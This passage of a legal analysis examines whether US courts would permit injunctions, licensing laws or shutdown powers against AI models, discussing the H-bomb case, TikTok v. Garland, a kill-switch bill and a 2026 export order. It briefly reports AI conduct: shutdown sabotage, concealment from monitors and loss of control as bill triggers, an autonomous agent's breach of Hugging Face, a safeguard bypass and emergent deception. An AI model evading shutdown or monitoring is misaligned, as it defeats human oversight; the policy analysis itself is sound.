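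The magazine mainly argued that Morland had used information that was already public. Warren accepted that some of it was, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, had said the same in a sworn statement for the government. Warren added that selecting and combining scattered facts takes skill, and that the result can reveal more than the separate sources do. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also requires advanced industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build the bomb sooner, and that even delaying such a nation could matter.

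Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on the grounds that the papers were historical, that the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and that no statute had authorized the injunction. The second ground is wrong, because White had written, in an opinion Stewart joined, that disclosure would do substantial damage. The third is much stronger, although Warren weakened it by concluding that he could have issued the injunction even without a statute.

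Warren's central argument was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to an irreversible nuclear war. In effect, he applied Hand's formula without the discount for improbability. He compared the worst result of each mistake without estimating how likely the article was to lead to a war, and by that reasoning the government would win whenever it could describe a terrible enough outcome.

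The same gap appears in Warren's findings of fact. He found that publication "could" help a nation move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed, but also that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Stewart's test requires that publication will cause such damage, while the evidence Warren described mostly supports a finding that it could. He treated the faster spread of nuclear weapons as the damage itself, which made it easier to call the damage immediate.

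Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction and first proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge mediate the dispute over the technical passages. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which predicted similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren issued the injunction on March 26 after the magazine rejected the proposal, according to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

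### How the case collapsed

Evidence that the secret was already public emerged almost immediately. On April 3 Ray Kidder, a physicist at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory, sent Bethe several documents that he believed bore "directly and importantly" on the case. Four came from a Soviet physicist's 1976 disclosures, according to letters published in Morland (2002). Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), a public radio station, that a more revealing government document had been on open library shelves at Los Alamos. The injunction also barred Knoll from discussing the article's contents and from confirming or denying what others had published, so he struggled to explain the dispute to the public. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a classified opinion that the magazine could not read, according to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia.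 A developer that challenges an order based on secret government tests could face the same difficulty.

Others then tried to show that no secret was left to protect. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying the published sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it (Parker, 2009). Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the bomb in a letter to another senator. *The Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published Hansen's letter in full on September 16, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, *The Progressive*'s own account. The Justice Department gave up the next day and moved to end a restraining order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court vacated the injunction, and Morland's article appeared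 in November.

Warren's opinion is only weak precedent for later decisions on classified information, because a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges and this one never went through a full appeal. Parker writes that it still provides precedent, and it does give the government one of very few examples of an injunction against publishing technical information that private citizens had assembled.

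### When rivals have the same ability

The collapse of the case lets a developer argue that an order against one company removes little of the danger if anyone can already download an equally capable model. White raised this doubt in the Pentagon Papers case, noting that many unauthorized people already had access to the documents. Burger made it a formal question in *Nebraska Press*.

The comparison between a model and a secret is imperfect, however, because a secret is out once one newspaper prints it, while an available rival model may only partly match the new one's abilities. The rival may succeed less often, cost more to run or refuse the requests that worry officials. The government would ask the judge to consider what the new release adds, much as Warren asked whether Morland's article was more complete than anything already in print.

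How rivals provide their models would also matter. The government can seek an order against a competitor's hosted model too, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so an equally capable open model is much better evidence for the developer than a hosted one. If open models haven't caught up yet but are expected to within months, the government can still argue, as Warren did, that the delay is valuable. That argument supports an order lasting a few months, while defenders prepare, much better than an indefinite one.

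### Orders that escape the label

The government can avoid these tests if its order targets something other than what people say. For example, courts allow preliminary injunctions in copyright and trademark cases, and most federal appeals courts do not apply the prior restraint doctrine to commercial speech, as Justia notes. The annotation also quotes a 2003 California Supreme Court decision under which only content-based injunctions count as prior restraints. That case concerned DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program in *Corley*. The California rule is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of *Alexander*, since an injunction against posting code forbids a communication in advance. But if other courts follow the California rule, the reason for a halt order will often decide which test applies.

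The most important recent example is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). A federal law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. About 170 million Americans used the app, and many posted on it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the ban was due to take effect. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. It treated the law as content-neutral because the government's concern that China could collect Americans' personal data was unrelated to what anyone posted. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the prior restraint tests.

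Three features of the ruling would help the government defend a halt. The justices held that the law could name a single company and still be content-neutral. They gave substantial weight to officials' predictions about what China might do, whereas Brennan would have demanded proof. And they treated the ban as conditional because TikTok could keep operating under a different owner. An order that bars a foreign-controlled chatbot from American app stores until its owner sells it would closely resemble this law.

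The ruling offers less support for an order against an American developer whose model is considered dangerous. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and relied on foreign control and the scale of data collection. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court upheld the law on the data concern alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral. Officials who halt a model because of what it tells users would be relying on something closer to the manipulation argument.

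### Blocking a research paper

Suppose researchers at an AI company plan to publish a cheaper method of training powerful models, and the government asks a judge to stop them. Their paper is speech because it explains a method to other people, and an order against it would be based on its content. Mark and Scher therefore consider the classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint". Classification alone would not physically stop publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to sue to try to stop newspapers from publishing them. But a law that made certain AI research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created, would let prosecutors threaten researchers without first getting an injunction.

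The first serious dispute would be over authority. Mark and Scher find no existing statute that lets an agency classify sensitive AI research as such. Without one, the government would face the objection White and Marshall raised in 1971. If Congress passed a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, the government could cite *Progressive*. But "data on the design of atomic weapons" describes a fairly narrow field, whereas a phrase such as "methods for training powerful models" could cover much of ordinary computer science.

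The parties would then dispute whether the harm was direct and immediate. Somebody would have to read the paper, obtain enough computing power, train a model and misuse it. Warren accepted a similar chain of events, but nobody doubted the destructive power of the weapon in his case. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. A court would need to consider current evidence, but evidence about a finished model does not show that a particular training method will surely cause harm. Other laboratories might also discover the method independently. But secrecy could be more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because fewer physical barriers remain once someone knows the method.

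An order like this would probably fail today. The government would have a better case for blocking a few technical details that enable a specific attack, especially if the researchers could publish the rest. In *Progressive*, it asked to delete only parts of the article, and Warren relied on that when he concluded that the public debate could continue without those parts.

### Blocking a model that can hack

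Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and officials seek an order blocking its release. The developer must first show that the release is speech, which remains unsettled for both weights and hosted access. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model can do to computers, as in *Corley*. Mark and Scher similarly argue that safety tests aimed at dangerous conduct could be content-neutral. They concede that the line between conduct and speech is hard to draw, because a model acts mostly by producing text. For example, the same few lines of code can help a defender fix a flaw and an attacker exploit it.

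If the judge accepts the government's account, intermediate scrutiny applies and the parties would then dispute whether the order is too broad. Blocking the whole model would also block its help with essays, medical questions and legitimate programming. The developer could propose releasing the model with its hacking abilities disabled or limited to verified security teams. The government would have to show that such safeguards fail too often. It would have a stronger argument against publishing the weights, because users could remove the safeguards from their own copies.

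If the judge instead finds that the order is based on content, strict scrutiny would apply at a minimum. Mark and Scher argue that harms that have not yet happened can satisfy this test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But *Holder* concerned a criminal statute, not an injunction. If the judge treated the order as a classic prior restraint, Stewart's requirement of near-certain and immediate damage would apply again.

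The standard example of a permissible restraint is a ban on publishing a ship's sailing date, even though publication harms nobody until an enemy decides to attack. This weakens the argument, which the developer would probably make, that any harm from the model is indirect because it depends on a criminal's later decision to use it. It would be harder to establish how certain and how serious the attacks would be. Successful tests against realistic networks would be much better evidence than a general forecast about advanced AI, but they would not show how many attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do. The government's case would be strongest if it could identify particular vulnerable systems, show that no available model could already break into them, and ask for a delay only until their operators had repaired them.

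## Could a licensing or emergency shutdown law for AI models survive in court?

In the orders discussed so far, a judge weighs the danger of one speaker's article or model. An approval law would make every large developer wait for an official's permission before training or releasing a model, even if no one thought that model was dangerous. Writers on AI policy call this approval regulation. It is broader than an injunction and more like English press licensing, but the Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech.

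A judge considering an injunction mainly asks how grave, certain and immediate the harm is. With a licensing law, the judge also asks how long officials may take, what standards bind them, and who must go to court and prove the case. A legislature can settle these points when it writes the law. Mark and Scher call a licensing system an "administrative" prior restraint, as opposed to a "classic" one, and they expect a well-drafted version for AI models to survive.

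### What the film censorship case requires

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but it prosecuted and convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The justices did not forbid states to screen films in advance, but they set conditions:

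1. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to stop it.
2. Until the court rules, any restraint may only keep things as they are, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.
4. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech. The exhibitor does not have to prove the opposite.

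Maryland's law met none of the requirements. An exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to start the lawsuit, persuade the judge and keep the film off the screen during the case, and nothing guaranteed a quick ruling. Justice William Brennan reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor may care less about free expression than a court would. He also thought an exhibitor might not find one film worth a long lawsuit. A large AI developer can afford the lawsuit, but its model loses much of its value if rivals overtake it before the case ends, so an open-ended delay could have the same effect as a refusal.

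The Ninth Circuit applied these conditions to software in its withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. The panel objected that the encryption rules set no firm deadline for the whole process, denied applicants court review, and let officials refuse a license on broad national security and foreign policy grounds.

Following the procedures *Freedman* requires does not by itself make a refusal lawful. Film boards could lawfully reject only films outside the First Amendment's protection, which in practice meant obscene ones. No similar exception covers information that is merely dangerous. If an agency refuses to license a model because of the content of its answers, and those answers are protected speech, the agency must follow *Freedman*'s procedures and have a reason that satisfies strict scrutiny.

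### Mayors, newspapers and park permits

The city of Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper vending boxes on public property. He could refuse a permit for any reason, as long as he stated it, and could attach any conditions he thought necessary and reasonable. The *Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three.

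The majority objected to the mayor's unlimited power without requiring evidence that he had abused it. A newspaper that depends on a mayor's goodwill may soften its coverage, and an open-ended standard makes it hard to prove afterwards why the mayor refused a permit. An AI law that let officials reject any model they considered "unsafe" or "against the public interest" would create the same risk. A developer awaiting approval might train its model to avoid criticizing the president without anyone outside the company knowing.

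The Court limited this rule to licensing laws closely connected to expression or to conduct commonly associated with expression, so government lawyers would again compare model approval to a building permit.

A permit rule is much easier for the government to defend if officials do not judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged a rule that required a permit for park events with more than 50 people. Officials had 14 days to decide, or 28 if they gave notice of an extension. They could refuse only on 13 listed grounds, such as a conflicting booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event, and had to explain a refusal in writing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the park district did not have to follow *Freedman*'s safeguards, such as starting a lawsuit each time it refused a permit.

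Mark and Scher conclude from *Thomas* that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge check their decisions. *Thomas* was also an easier case than one about model approval would be, because an organizer who lost one park date could hold the rally on another day or in another place, while a developer barred from releasing a model could not release it elsewhere.

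### Would model approval pass?

Mark and Scher argue that an approval law for models could meet all of these conditions by setting clear standards, requiring prompt decisions, allowing review in court and making the government justify each refusal. They also claim that safety tests target conduct, using the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that asks users to talk about something else when they raise the Tiananmen Square protests. They consider DeepSeek's refusal censorship, but think stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct.

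That contrast is less useful than it looks, because both refusals stop a person from reading certain text and differ in how good the reason is. Mark and Scher largely concede this a few lines later. They say that bioweapon instructions would still be speech, that screening for them will probably require filtering text by content, and that such a rule would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. They think it could pass if the law tied each test to a narrow, written description of the danger. They suggest that drafters draw on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which those companies define their own risk levels. They add that the Supreme Court has said narrow tailoring need not be perfect.

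Their stronger evidence is that other courts have upheld restrictions on code since *Bernstein*, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley*. One federal trial judge, for example, allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute and a critic of licensing, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free by default to try new technologies without first persuading an official that they are safe. For an information technology, this argument is constitutional as well as economic. If people use a tool mainly to write, read and learn, requiring approval for it looks a lot like licensing printing presses, whatever safeguards the law includes.

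That argument is too broad as a description of current law. *Freedman* left room for film licensing even though films are protected speech, and the federal government has licensed broadcasters for about a century. But these examples give a regulator only limited support, because the states abandoned their film boards and the Court justified tighter control of broadcasting by the scarcity of frequencies, which has no clear equivalent in AI. Judges would be suspicious of pre-approval but would not necessarily forbid it.

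Mark and Scher also report the objection that retraining a model can have side effects on unrelated outputs. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models became more malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Other studies have found political slants in models, and some safety training makes those slants worse. A developer that retrains a model to pass a government test on weapons might therefore change how it discusses elections. Mark and Scher reply that a better understanding of models should reduce such effects. A court would probably treat them as incidental, which intermediate scrutiny tolerates up to a point, unless the developer could show that officials knew about a particular slant and wanted it.

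### Why Congress would have to act first

No federal agency now has express power to license AI models in general, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provided only for voluntary review. An agency that tried to base a licensing system on an older law would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides an issue of great economic or political importance.

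The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that such a large change needed clearer authorization from Congress. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would also raise a major question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024.

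Agencies lost a second advantage in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means, although a careful and consistent reading by the agency may still persuade them.

President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order on AI, which a later order revoked. The Act lets the president prioritize defense contracts, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher think it might support a duty to report large training runs. They doubt it could support a ban on releasing a model, because Congress wrote it to secure defense supplies, not to keep products off the market.

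Even with a new law, an agency normally has to write rules before it can enforce them, which is slow. It drafts a proposal, sends it to a White House office for review, publishes it, takes and answers public comments, and sends the final version back for another review. Each review can take 90 days, and the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60. Together, the two reviews and the comment period can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. A complex rule may need 180 days for comments.

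If the agency wants the same information from ten or more companies, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. The agency might need to repeat the process whenever a new kind of model made its old questions useless.

Agencies can avoid the delay by skipping public comment, which they may do for rules on military or foreign affairs functions, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. An appeals court accepted a good-cause claim for a 2003 aviation security rule, even though the agency issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. But judges read the good-cause exception narrowly, and a trial judge blocked the federal mask mandate for travelers during the COVID-19 pandemic partly on the ground that the agency had misused the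 exception. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI approval rules from these procedures outright.

Setting thresholds quickly makes them harder for an agency to defend in court. The agency must show that they are not arbitrary, and comments from outside experts help it build that record. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the main standards into the law itself and leaving the agency to fill in technical details.

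### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23. The bill would let a company release a model without permission, but the company would have to keep the technical ability to shut the model down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

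The Secretary could act after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
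- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary could order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down, as long as the response was proportionate. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The department could impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

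The bill is well protected against a major questions challenge because it explicitly grants the shutdown power. That power does not clearly extend to training, however, since every action the bill lists concerns a system that is already running. Most of the triggers depend on what a system has done, rather than on a forecast or the subject of its answers, so the government has a good argument that the law is content-neutral. That argument would be weaker if the damage came from what people read, for example if a chatbot's false report about a bank started a run on deposits.

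Unguided discretion is a bigger problem. In Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors describe a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much broader. It would cover a coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission, even if nobody was harmed. The duty to respond proportionately limits what the Secretary could then order, but that standard is loose. Under *Loper Bright*, a court also would not defer to the department's view of what "loss of control" means.

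The bill also does not meet the requirements of *Freedman*. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order's date to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the shutdown. It also does not assign the burden of proof. As under the Maryland law in *Freedman*, the company would have to start the court case, not the government.

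If a court found the law content-neutral, some of these gaps would be acceptable under *Thomas*. The trigger for deaths and large losses would then probably survive. The loss-of-control trigger would be more likely to be struck down, but Congress could fix it fairly easily by requiring evidence of serious harm or an immediate risk of it.

The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the operator offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill might not cover a newly released model, because the model earned nothing the year before. The department could change these definitions by rule, and a court might read them to include revenue from a company's earlier models.

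The bill might also not cover the incident that preceded it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

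At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. Before the midterm elections, President Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Giella thought Trump might have to reconsider on AI.

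### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a more ambitious law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. He would also let the government block risky training, and would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

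A power to block training raises a weaker free-speech objection than a power to block release, because running code on a company's own computers is closer to conduct. But the danger would be harder to prove, because officials would have no finished model to test and would have to rely on forecasts from the planned computing power and from earlier models. A developer could challenge a decision to block training as arbitrary even if the First Amendment did not apply.

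The waiting period looks more likely to survive in court. If the law defined "much stronger" by a measurable test, every company would face the same delay and no official would have to judge a particular model's merits. That would leave little room for the favoritism that worried the Court in *Lakewood*. And because the delay would restrict a company's internal use of a model, the public would lose little speech directly.

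Anthropic had already proposed in June that the government have the power to block releases. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply that power to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". He limited the power to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and asked for safeguards against political favoritism. Those limits help, but a word like "unacceptable" is risky under *Lakewood*. Congress would have to say how much added danger is too much, and how officials should measure it.

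Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that the June proposals would draw a similar accusation, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

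The objection has some merit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun to follow his principles voluntarily, so a law based on them would burden his company less than rivals that have not. The size thresholds in the June plan protect small start-ups, but not a mid-sized challenger that has just crossed them. Still, the objection is a weak legal argument by itself, since courts do not usually strike down a law because a company lobbied for it. It would be stronger if an agency's decisions favored particular developers, or if the law exempted models as dangerous as those it covers.

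The politics may change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### A draft clause

A legislature that wanted both an approval rule and an emergency power could draft them along these lines. The wording is only an illustration, and the law would still need definitions and penalties.

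> (a) At least 28 days before releasing a covered model, a developer shall give the Agency access to test it. (b) The Agency may oppose the release only if its tests show that the model, with its planned safeguards in place, can (1) break into critical infrastructure without human help, or (2) substantially help a person make a biological weapon, and that no publicly available model can already do the same. (c) The Agency shall not consider the opinions a model expresses. (d) Within the 28 days, the Agency shall either clear the model or ask the Court to block its release. If the Agency does neither, the developer may release the model. (e) The Agency must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The Court shall decide the facts for itself within 60 days. If it has not ruled by then, the developer may release the model. (f) An order shall restrict no more of the model than the danger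 requires, and shall expire after 90 days unless the Agency proves its case again. (g) If a released model causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend, the Agency may suspend it for seven days. Only the Court may extend the suspension, and only if the Agency proves the need for it. (h) The Agency may issue its first rules without prior public comment, but shall invite comments within 60 days afterwards.

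Under this clause, a developer would wait at most 88 days for the court's first ruling, 28 for the agency and 60 for the judges.

| Feature | Precedent it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed deadlines, with release allowed if officials or judges miss them | *Freedman*: a brief restraint and a prompt decision in court |
| The agency goes to court and proves its case | *Freedman*: the burden is on the censor |
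| Named dangers that tests must demonstrate | *Lakewood* and *Thomas*: standards that guide officials and let judges check them |
| No account of a model's opinions | *Lakewood*: no room to punish disfavored views |
| Comparison with available models; narrow orders that expire | *Nebraska Press*: the order must actually help, and milder measures must be inadequate |
| Express power to block a release or suspend a model | *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*: clear authority from Congress |

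Subsection (h) answers no precedent about speech. It is there to avoid the delay of ordinary rulemaking.

The 60-day limit has some support. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law on obscene imports by reading two deadlines into it: 14 days for the government to go to court, and 60 more for the court to decide. The agency's 28 days are harder to defend. They match the longest period in *Thomas*, but that case involved no judgment about content, so a court might require something closer to 14 days. Officials could then need access to a model before its training was complete.

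The biological weapons test is the part of the clause most vulnerable to a legal challenge. It depends on what a model tells its users, so a court could apply strict scrutiny to it even though subsection (c) forbids officials to consider opinions. The infrastructure test is closer to a rule about conduct. Congress should put the two tests in separate sections and provide that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

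## Was the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lawful?

Congress has passed no licensing law for AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 Anthropic needed a license to provide two of its models to foreigners. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. The department had a plausible claim to control the models' weights, but a much weaker claim to control how most customers used the models, by sending prompts to Anthropic's servers and reading the answers. Officials withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

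### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

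At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. In export control law, "foreign person" covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

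Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. President Trump's adviser David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On this account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, previously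 known software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that, in one case, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's account is more specific than Sacks's, though it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government published no technical evidence while the order was in force. On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office whether other available models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard.

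The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, after Anthropic had added a filter aimed at the reported bypass, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

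Anthropic promised the government that it would give official testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of work it was already doing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

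### The two grounds Commerce gave

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. An "is informed" letter is quicker because it immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without public comment. BIS has regularly used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security found the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

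Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports" of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or support a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. BIS's published text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and two groups of heavily sanctioned countries. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard.

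A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would interest such organizations, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about them. But Lutnick's order covered every foreigner in every country. Government lawyers could answer that the regulation mentions "diversion", and that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Canada under a false name. That is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the listed countries, though it is much harder to describe every transfer to a foreigner, including those to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, as "specific exports".

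The license offered little relief, since BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

Lutnick's second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of the 2018 Act that covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The section helps the government by expressly allowing interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a license. But those controls apply only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. The House members asked Lutnick whether the department had completed that process before acting against the two models. If it had not, this ground fails regardless of what the models can do.

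The section also requires the Secretary, when choosing how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The order treats a Canadian programmer and a Chinese military agency alike, so there is little sign that the Secretary considered these factors.

Both grounds assume that the models are controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the control list through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

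### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Even if the models are controlled technology, the government must still show that Anthropic exported them when it answered a customer. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include both an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States and the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported them to China.

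BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* says that technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. It also covers the use of passwords and similar "access information", but only where that use causes a release. An API key therefore does not by itself turn ordinary access into an export.

A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model. The essay relies partly on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. The conclusion is much the same for customers abroad, because the weights stay on American servers. Reddie's *Commerce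 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

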